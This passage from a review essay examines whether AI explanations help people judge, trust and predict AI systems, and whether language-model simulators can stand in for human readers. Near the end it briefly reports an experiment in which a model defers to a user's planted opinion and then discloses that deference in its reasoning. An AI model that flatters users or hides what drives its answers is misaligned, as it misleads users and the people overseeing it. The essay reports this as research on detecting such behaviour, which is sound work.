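In the first half, agreeing more with the AI was sensible, because the researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people with the same information. In the second half, people could do better than the AI, but those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about 4 points more often than those who didn't. They also gained less from the extra rating. That doesn't prove they made worse decisions in the second half, because part of the difference in gains comes from their slightly better results in the first.

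Extensive reasoning had no more effect on the hiring managers than brief reasoning, although longer explanations had raised confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. This is possibly because their participants saw all three lengths, so a nine-word answer could make the next explanation look thorough, while each hiring manager saw only one amount of reasoning. The measures also differ, because a person can become a little more confident in a recommendation without changing a yes-or-no decision. Few of the people judging exam answers knew the subject, so length was one of the few things they could go by, while the hiring managers had ratings and had already made their own decision. Neither experiment tested which of these differences matters.

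### Flaws that readers miss

People might reasonably trust an AI's reasoning more if they had read it critically and found nothing wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in such reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had added one kind of flaw to some of the reasoning texts.

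| Reasoning text | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details, and trust was lower in those groups. Missing steps were much harder to notice, and they were the most common flaw in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six models. However, some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

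People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who read flawless reasoning (trust ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported a flaw gave a rating of only 1.99. Noticing a flaw may well lower trust, but people who disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for flaws.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. When the text used confident words such as "definitely", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "perhaps". These averages seem to include texts without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was greatest for texts with missing steps.

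Park and colleagues found that tone made no significant difference to trust or agreement. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Those statements were directly about the answer, and the questions were factual, whereas Park and colleagues changed individual words within an argument about right and wrong, on which most readers would have had their own opinion.

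An explanation can also give people false evidence of what a system can do. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) studied small research systems that answer questions about pictures. For half of the questions, the researchers secretly gave the system a black-and-white copy of a picture that participants saw in colour. They used only questions the system answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it. When asked what season a photo showed, one system without colour answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", though it could only have guessed that the trees were green.

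Eighty people saw only the systems' answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. For the black-and-white pictures, explanations raised the average rating of the systems' ability to recognise colours from about 1.7 to 2.2 out of 5, although the systems had no colour to recognise. The average rating for overall competence rose from about 1.7 to 2.0. These ratings are still low, since every answer was wrong.

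The rating for recognising shapes rose too, from about 2.2 to 2.8. That may have made it more accurate, because a black-and-white picture still shows shapes. But the explanations also raised people's rating of the one ability that the researchers had taken away.

### What helps people reject a wrong answer?

The most useful evidence on this comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 US adults answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the invented chatbot that also appears in the later experiment on companion videos. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

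| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when Theta gave sources.

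The best version depends on how often the chatbot is right. With Theta, people were most accurate with sources alone (53%, against 48% with an explanation alone). But if a chatbot were right 90% of the time, and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would be right 74% of the time with both sources and an explanation, 72% with an explanation alone, and 69% with sources alone.

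Most participants (189 of 308) never opened the links, and 45 did every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them and about 20% when Theta gave no links. Those who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and they still answered incorrectly most of the time. The linked sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the benefit might disappear with irrelevant links like the one in Copilot's answer about thyme.

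Showing people the evidence for an AI's answers can also lower their trust in the AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface, but didn't rely on it significantly less. Some may not have had time to act on their doubts.

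Contradictions can help people spot wrong answers because people can notice them without looking anything up. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues had only three contradictory explanations and hadn't introduced them deliberately, so the questions may account for part of the difference. But the later Theta experiment used deliberate contradictions and found a similar effect. Contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's verdict in the 2023 experiment.

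A chatbot could also present the case against its own answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim, then showed people both arguments side by side. On claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with that explanation to 56% with both arguments. On claims where the single explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because the argument for the wrong side was sometimes convincing. Accuracy with both arguments was not significantly higher in either case than with Wikipedia passages.

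Steyvers and colleagues studied whether a chatbot's wording could convey its real confidence. In their second experiment, they assigned the phrases "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of the model's confidence, then selected the ratings where the phrase happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

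In the selected ratings, people's discrimination was between 0.65 and 0.69 for the three models, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 with ordinary explanations. Calibration error also fell for all three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 rather than 0.69, still above the original 0.59. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so people might react differently to one.

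The matched wording made people better at recognising doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They didn't know the right answers and had nowhere to look them up. Outside an experiment, people can search for a better answer when they doubt the one they have, so the wording could be more useful than this result suggests.

### Do people question answers in everyday use?

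People may be more critical when they have asked the question themselves. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied about 98,000 real conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release, the latest from 2025. They used a language model to classify users' replies to the chatbot's answers. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

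So people do question chatbots outside the laboratory, but the figure covers only answers that got a reply. The answers it leaves out may include many that people accepted. It also misses anyone who checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it. Questioning was unevenly spread. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned about 71% or more of the answers.

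The chatbots seldom gave users the kind of help that worked with Theta. About 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals produced many false matches and the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw.

Users were somewhat more likely to dispute an answer, rather than accept it, when the saved conversation included reasoning text. This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, where reasoning increased agreement. But these users weren't randomly assigned to see reasoning, and the records don't show whether they read it. Biswas and Lin also didn't determine whether the disputed answers were wrong, so their figures can't show whether everyday users are better than the people in the experiments at telling right answers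 from wrong ones.

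## How can one tell whether a person has understood?

Researchers who propose a new kind of explanation seldom check whether anyone understands it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI but could confirm a study with people in only 128 of them (0.7%).

That figure is almost certainly too low. To keep the number of papers manageable, Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". This left 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic and 109 had no human evaluation. But "study" wasn't on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". It would also miss *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin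 and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments with almost 300 people but uses none of the required phrases in its abstract. They also excluded workshop papers and papers in languages other than English.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. That is probably a better estimate for papers that propose a method, but it is still a small minority.

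The 128 human studies were often weak too. Thirteen omit the number of participants. Many measured only whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

### One reader, seven answers

There are better questions, but they measure different things, and one person can do well on some and badly on others. Suppose Nadia is the refused loan applicant with 3 years of on-time payments and 4 loans. The lender sends her only the counterfactual explanation, that it would have approved her with 4 years and 2 loans. She concludes that a longer payment record helps, which is true, and that fewer loans are always better, which is false. A researcher then asks her seven questions.

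| Measure | Question | Nadia's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the lender's system? | 6 out of 7 | High |
| Account of the system | How does it work? | "A longer record helps, and fewer loans are always better." | Half right |
| Comprehension | Would 4 years and 2 loans have been enough? | Yes | Right |
| Limits of the explanation | Did your loans count more than your payment record? | Yes | Wrong, because the letter doesn't show this |
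| Prediction | Would the lender approve someone with 5 years and 5 loans? | No | Right (score 35) |
| Prediction | Would it approve someone with 5 years and no loans? | Yes | Wrong (score 45) |
| Decision | What will you do before you apply again? | Close two loans and wait a year | Right, if the rule stays the same |

A researcher who asked only about her rating, the facts in the letter and her plans would report that the letter works, while one who also asked about the letter's limits and the applicant with no loans would report that it misleads people.

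### Ratings and satisfaction

Asking people how well they understand is quick and easy. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. It distinguishes this from an explanation's "goodness", which independent judges can assess with a checklist. Neither measure shows whether the user's understanding of the system is accurate.

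Medical studies nevertheless usually measure understanding with ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. Of the 33 that measured understanding, 17 relied only on participants' own reports, and just two used a questionnaire to test participants' mental models. The review counts agreement with "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret" as a measure of understanding an explanation, and Nadia would readily agree with a similar statement about her letter.

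People can be equally satisfied with a useful explanation and a useless one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a Social Security pension. During practice, a third of them got useful explanations, for example that a couple with short lifespans should claim early to receive more years of payments. Another third got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest saw only the correct ages. Everyone then took a test without help.

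People given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. Yet the two groups given explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI within half a point of each other on a 7-point scale.

Even the test results depend on how the answers are scored. For the same answers, the advantage of useful explanations over none wasn't statistically significant when measured in years of error (p = 0.07), but it was when measured by participants' bonus (p = 0.04). The bonus shrank with each year of error and reached zero at four.

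Some ratings in this experiment did track performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their error on every choice, so they may simply have been reporting how the test went.

People can also score higher on a test of understanding without feeling that they understand more. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm sorts graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some saw how the algorithm added up an applicant's weighted attributes, while others saw only applicants and the resulting decisions. Some could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse. A control group saw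 only a list of the attributes.

| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Decisions, browsing only | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Decisions and workings, browsing only | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Decisions, adjustable | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Decisions and workings, adjustable | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Showing people the algorithm's workings added between 0.6 and 0.8 correct answers but at most 0.05 points to their ratings of their own understanding. The paper reports a gain of 1.09 answers, but its analysis seems to count the control group among those who saw decisions without workings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's complexity underestimated how well they understood it. Letting people adjust the details raised both their scores and their ratings, but took longer.

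People's ratings of their own understanding also depend partly on who is answering. In the same experiment, people with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but scored no better. People with a degree got about one more answer right, though they didn't rate themselves higher.

An explanation can teach people something and still lower their rating of their own understanding, because it shows them how much they didn't know. *Information That Matters* therefore proposes also asking people how much new information they gained. Researchers can also ask for the rating twice. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, participants rated their understanding after the explanation and again after tasks that tested it. A lower second rating would suggest that people had overestimated their understanding.

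### Accounts and quiz questions

When people describe a system in their own words, they can reveal beliefs that no researcher thought to ask about, as Nadia did when she wrote "always". But if she had written only that the lender considers payments and loans, which is correct, her false belief would have stayed hidden. Such descriptions are also hard to score. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, which favours people who say a lot, provided most of it is right.

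Asking people to explain a system can also change what they understand about it. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves, which they might never do outside the experiment.

Comprehension questions are easier to score, but a person can often answer them by repeating the explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study they describe, most medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor factors, but the explanations did not make the model understandable.

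People may also answer from general knowledge without using the explanation. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Kölmel and colleagues similarly labelled their inputs A to E. But hiding names makes the task less like reading a real letter, and the unnamed attributes made some participants distrust the algorithm.

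Questions whose right answer is "cannot infer", like those Xuan and colleagues used, test whether readers know what an explanation leaves out, not whether they know the model. A loan officer who knew the lender's full rule could say what mattered most in Nadia's case, but would lose a point for doing so because the answer isn't in the letter.

### Predicting what the model will do

Correctly predicting a model's outputs in new cases suggests that a person has a good mental model of it, but a high score may only mean that the cases were easy. The invented lender's applicants can have 0 to 5 years of payments and 0 to 5 loans, and it approves two of the 36 possible combinations. Someone who had never seen an explanation could answer "refused" every time and be right in 94% of cases.

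Hase and Bansal designed their test to separate what people learn from explanations from what they can work out anyway. They tested 32 students on two models. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students went through four stages:

1. They studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
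2. They predicted the outputs for new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

The counterfactual test, in which students predicted the effect of changing a case, also had a round without explanations and a round with them.

In the forward test, the model was wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't do well by assuming that it would give the true answer. They never saw explanations for the test cases, because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME explanations, for example, came with the model's predicted probability.

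Across both kinds of test, students were right 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes before they saw any explanation. A researcher who tested them only afterwards might have credited the explanations with all of this accuracy. Of the ten combinations of model and explanation method, only LIME with the income model produced a clear gain, of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Even if no method worked, at least one of ten comparisons would show a result that strong about 13% of the time. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right.

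These students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, so the results may not hold for lay users. No group studied the cases twice without explanations, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice. Language models that take prediction tests in place of people can do adequately without the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

Right-or-wrong scoring can hide differences as well. If a test is so easy that everyone passes, or so hard that everyone fails, two explanations will look equally good. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, had 69 people with no background in AI predict the moves of a program that plays an expanded form of tic-tac-toe. They compared two versions of its explanations and measured how far off each prediction was:

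Prediction error = | program's score for the move it made − program's score for the move the person predicted |

If the program scored two moves equally, predicting either one gave an error of zero. By this graded measure, the two versions of the explanations differed noticeably on 6 of the 17 moves, but on only 1 when Hamid and colleagues counted predictions as right or wrong. The measure also helped them find a fault in one version, which listed the program's five best options for the move it had just made. People kept choosing from this list after the game had changed direction. However, the researchers identified the six differences by looking at charts, so some may be due to chance.

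The same approach would work for the lender. If two readers both predict a refusal, one may expect a score of 49 and the other a score of 10, and asking them for the score would show who was closer.

### Making a real decision

Most explanations are supposed to help people do something, so the most direct test is whether they do it better. Buçinca and colleagues compared this test with the prediction task, using the same material for both. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

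One group of 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Another 65 people made the judgement themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
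| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task suggested that the two explanations were equally informative and that people liked the similar meals better. When people judged the meals themselves, they preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with it. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

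The researchers think the tasks gave different results because people must study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can ignore it when they are busy with a decision. Consistent with this, when 11 people in a small follow-up judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, which would be a problem for researchers who use this method to observe normal behaviour.

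This prediction task also had a weakness that Hase and Bansal's design avoids. Participants knew the true fat content of each meal, so anyone who ignored the explanation and assumed the AI was right would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% that participants scored.

Good decisions don't prove understanding either. With explanations, people judged 74% of the meals correctly, but they could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. Catching the AI's mistakes is a stricter test, though someone who knows a lot about food can pass it while knowing nothing about the AI. Nadia's plan to close two loans and wait a year follows from her letter, and she could carry it out while still believing that having no loans would be even better.

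It isn't always clear which decision to test. The 14 doctors and teachers in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* described 60 different actions they might take in response to an AI system, including calling a pharmacist and speaking to a colleague. An experiment in which people can only accept or reject the AI's advice would miss most of these.

### Problems that affect every measure

The doctors and teachers also didn't distinguish between the algorithm, its explanations and the rest of the interface. To them, "the system" included everything on the screen, even a "contact us" button. People who rate a system highly may therefore be praising its layout or the accuracy of its predictions. Researchers need to compare versions that differ only in the explanation, because wording the question more carefully can't fix this.

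Many studies are also too small. The healthcare studies had 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. An experiment that splits 34 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is far larger than most effects of explanations. A result of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation had no effect.

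Scores on different quizzes are hard to compare because the chance of guessing correctly varies. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect on yes-or-no questions, but almost halfway on questions with four options. Cheng and colleagues mixed several kinds of question in one quiz, so the control group's 4.6 correct answers are a more useful baseline than any calculated guessing rate.

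When people are tested also matters. The experiments on pensions, admissions and meals all showed people the explanations and tested them in the same session. Nadia may not apply for another loan for a year, and by then she may remember only that she should have fewer loans.

### What would a convincing study contain?

A convincing study of the lender's letter could work like this:

- **Purpose.** The researchers state in advance what readers should be able to do, such as choose a change that leads to approval or notice a wrong entry in their data.
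- **Participants.** They recruit people who apply for loans and have no training in machine learning. About 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.
- **Groups.** One group gets the decision and the letter, another gets the decision alone, and a third gets the decision with an equally long letter that explains nothing. The model and layout stay the same.
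- **Tests before and after.** All three groups predict scores for new applicants before they get any letter, and again afterwards. The change in the groups without a real explanation shows how much comes from practice.
- **Questions.** Some test cases contradict common sense, such as the applicant with no loans. Approvals and refusals are equally common, and some questions have "cannot tell from this letter" as the right answer.
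- **A decision with consequences.** Participants choose what to change before they reapply, and earn money if the lender would approve them. In some cases the lender has made a mistake for them to find.
- **A second test.** The researchers repeat the questions a few weeks later.
- **Ratings.** Participants rate their understanding before they learn their results, so that the researchers can identify people who are confident and wrong.

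The published report would also need to fully describe the participants, instructions, tasks and control groups, as Mueller and colleagues recommend for the whole field.

None of the studies above has all of these features, partly because of cost. Buçinca and colleagues concede that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the field down. If the lender can afford only part of this design, it should keep the group that gets no explanation, because otherwise it can't tell whether readers learned something from the letter or would have guessed it anyway.

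## Can a language model stand in for the human reader in these tests?

Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by giving the prediction test to a language model. They call this model the *simulator* because it predicts what another model will do. The explanations in these studies are mostly *self-explanations*, which a language model writes about its own answers.

Using a language model in place of human readers saves a lot of human work. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed an early form of the test for language models. When they used people on one dataset, each explanation took up to 30 judgements, ten from each of three annotators, who first had to pass an exam. By contrast, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions from language-model simulators. A simulator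 can also take the same test with and without an explanation and have no memory of its first attempt, which a person can't do.

### How the test works

Suppose a chatbot answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the chatbot, even though the answer about penguins is right. Chen and colleagues use this example to introduce *counterfactual simulatability*, or how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to changed questions. They found that predictions based on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time when there were two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible didn't lead to better predictions.

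Their test had no comparison round without explanations. Later studies add one, as Hase and Bansal did with students. Suppose a lender's chatbot refuses an applicant and gives a reason. A simulator receives the application and the refusal, predicts the chatbot's decisions on ten slightly different applications, and gets six right. It then receives the reason too and predicts again. It corrects three mistakes but gets one earlier correct prediction wrong, for a total of eight right.

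Gain = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

Normalized gain = (80% − 60%) / (100% − 60%) = 50%

Mayne and colleagues introduced the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that comes from the explanation. It makes results easier to compare, since a simulator that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points. You can't tell from either figure that the explanation made one correct prediction wrong.

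### People and models on similar tests

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the test to both people and models. The people were 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. They saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

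Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, acted as simulators on a larger set of questions, with explanations from three models.

| Who predicted | Gain from reasoning before the answer | Gain from justification after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| People | 2.0 points (both kinds combined) | 2.0 points (both kinds combined) |

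People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. A researcher with only the simulators' results would conclude that the explanations were very useful, but their main effect on people was to make them more confident in their predictions.

The scoring exaggerates the difference, though. The simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, GPT-4.1 attempted 77% of the questions without explanations and 92% with them, and its score rose from 66% to 81%. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. If random guessing would have got half of the skipped questions right, the gain falls from 15 points to about 7. These gains are approximate, because a few rows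 of the published results contain more correct answers than attempts, which is impossible.

The simulators' individual predictions weren't much like people's either. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as a person 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 did so 57% of the time in both rounds, averaged across the types of question. Coin tosses would agree with people 50% of the time.

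Chen and colleagues found better agreement with questions from the same collection. They used Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people scored 0.504 on average, and a person and GPT-4 scored 0.486. One likely reason is that the annotators had to judge what an explanation logically implied, could answer that it implied nothing, and had passed an exam on doing this. The student volunteers used whatever reasoning seemed sensible to them. So GPT-4 may be a fair substitute for a trained annotator who follows rules, but not necessarily for an ordinary reader.

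The volunteers' comments show that an ordinary reader can rely on a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. In Hong and Roth's example, one volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

### Why do two studies of self-explanations disagree?

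Mayne and colleagues argue that self-explanations do help with prediction. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes/no decisions from a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five simulators then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, which usually differed in one or two facts. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

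*Would this change your answer?* examines unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts. A simulator sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain code containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)", and it misstated the range of numbers the function produces in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Two Qwen models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour didn't improve any of the five simulators' predictions.

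The researchers then trained the two models on reports of investigations like the one above, to teach them to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations stated without hedging that specific edits would matter, and these claims were often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so a good explanation could help them less than it helped the weak ones, and a bad explanation could hurt them more.

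| | Mayne and colleagues | *Would this change your answer?* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | A yes/no decision based on a few facts | Unexpected behaviour in an open-ended reply |
| What changes | Usually one or two facts | Part of the prompt that an investigator suspected was the cause |
| What the simulator sees without the explanation | The case and the model's answer | The whole conversation |
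| Strongest simulator | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Gain from ordinary self-explanations | 3.8 to 10.8 points | None |

Simulator strength matters, but it can't be the main reason the two studies disagree. Stronger simulators did gain less in the study by Mayne and colleagues, where explanations raised the weakest simulator's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest's from 79.4% to 84.2%. But in the other study, ordinary explanations didn't help even the weak simulators. The choice of models to explain probably isn't the reason either, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations produced a gain of 8.1 points in one study and none in the other, although the model reasoned before answering only in the study that found the gain.

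The remaining possible reasons are the task and the baseline. A model that diagnoses heart disease can list the facts it treated as important, and the next patient's description contains the same kinds of facts. To explain its mistake about the function, Gemma would need much more unusual information about itself, namely that the names of the inputs had misled it. *Would this change your answer?* suggests the difference in tasks as a possible reason. A simulator that has read the whole conversation also has more information to use, even without an explanation. Neither study varied the task and the baseline separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

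Even the positive result is limited evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model family, using only models that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the normalized gain, depending on the family. The rest may reflect self-knowledge, as the researchers argue, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

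Explanations also made the simulators less likely to predict a change when a model's answer stayed the same. The simulators made this error 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. People without this tendency wouldn't benefit in the same way.

Despite the average gains, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Explanations of moral dilemmas produced only 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnoses.

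Some predictions may fail because a model can give different answers to the same question, even if the explanation is good. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness overlook this variation. Mayne and colleagues checked its effect for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A perfect predictor could still have achieved normalized gains of 78% and 91%, but the measured gains were only 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for some but not most of the failures.

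### Training a model to be predictable

Simulators can also provide feedback during training, when researchers need far more judgements than people could make. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning text that helped a simulator predict the models' answers to changed questions.

In one setting, each question contained a planted cue, such as the user's opinion. The simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. Its score combined how often it caught answers that the cue had changed with how often it avoided false alarms. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator caught 87% of the changed answers, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. After training, a model judging someone who had eaten her husband's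 donut still deferred to the user, but it now disclosed this in its reasoning, writing, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

The gain was much smaller for ordinary changed questions, at about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers also improved, because training had made those answers easier to predict without making the reasoning more informative. Improvements in one setting didn't carry over to the other, so a high score after training is evidence only about the kind of question used in training. Hase and Potts didn't test whether the new reasoning text helps people.

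### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A simulator can score well by doing the original task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation. The sorting model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 50%. But simulators that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, because they made many of the same mistakes as the sorting model.

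Good and bad explanations can then get the same score. One explanation associated dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the dentist category. The simulator scored 71.2% with both, although a lay user would probably learn more from the first.

Researchers can replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but this creates another shortcut. In the same study, an "explanation" that only gave each category's real name beat all the genuine explanations of its type, despite containing nothing about how the model worked. The paper recommends including such an empty explanation as a comparison, testing more cases that the model gets wrong, and using several simulators. Among their ordinary questions, Hase and Potts keep only those on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't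 succeed by giving its own answer.

Fluent writing alone doesn't seem to help simulators much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the most important piece of evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains. Putting an important sentence into a fixed template helped more. But we can't tell from a simulator's accuracy whether fluent writing would make a person overconfident, as GPT-4's explanations seem to have done with the student volunteers.

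### Which human comparisons would justify the substitution?

A simulator's gain from an explanation can understate or overstate how much the explanation would help a lay user. A strong simulator may gain nothing because it can already predict the model's behaviour, while a person who knows less would learn a lot. The simulator may also use information in the explanation that a person would overlook or misread.

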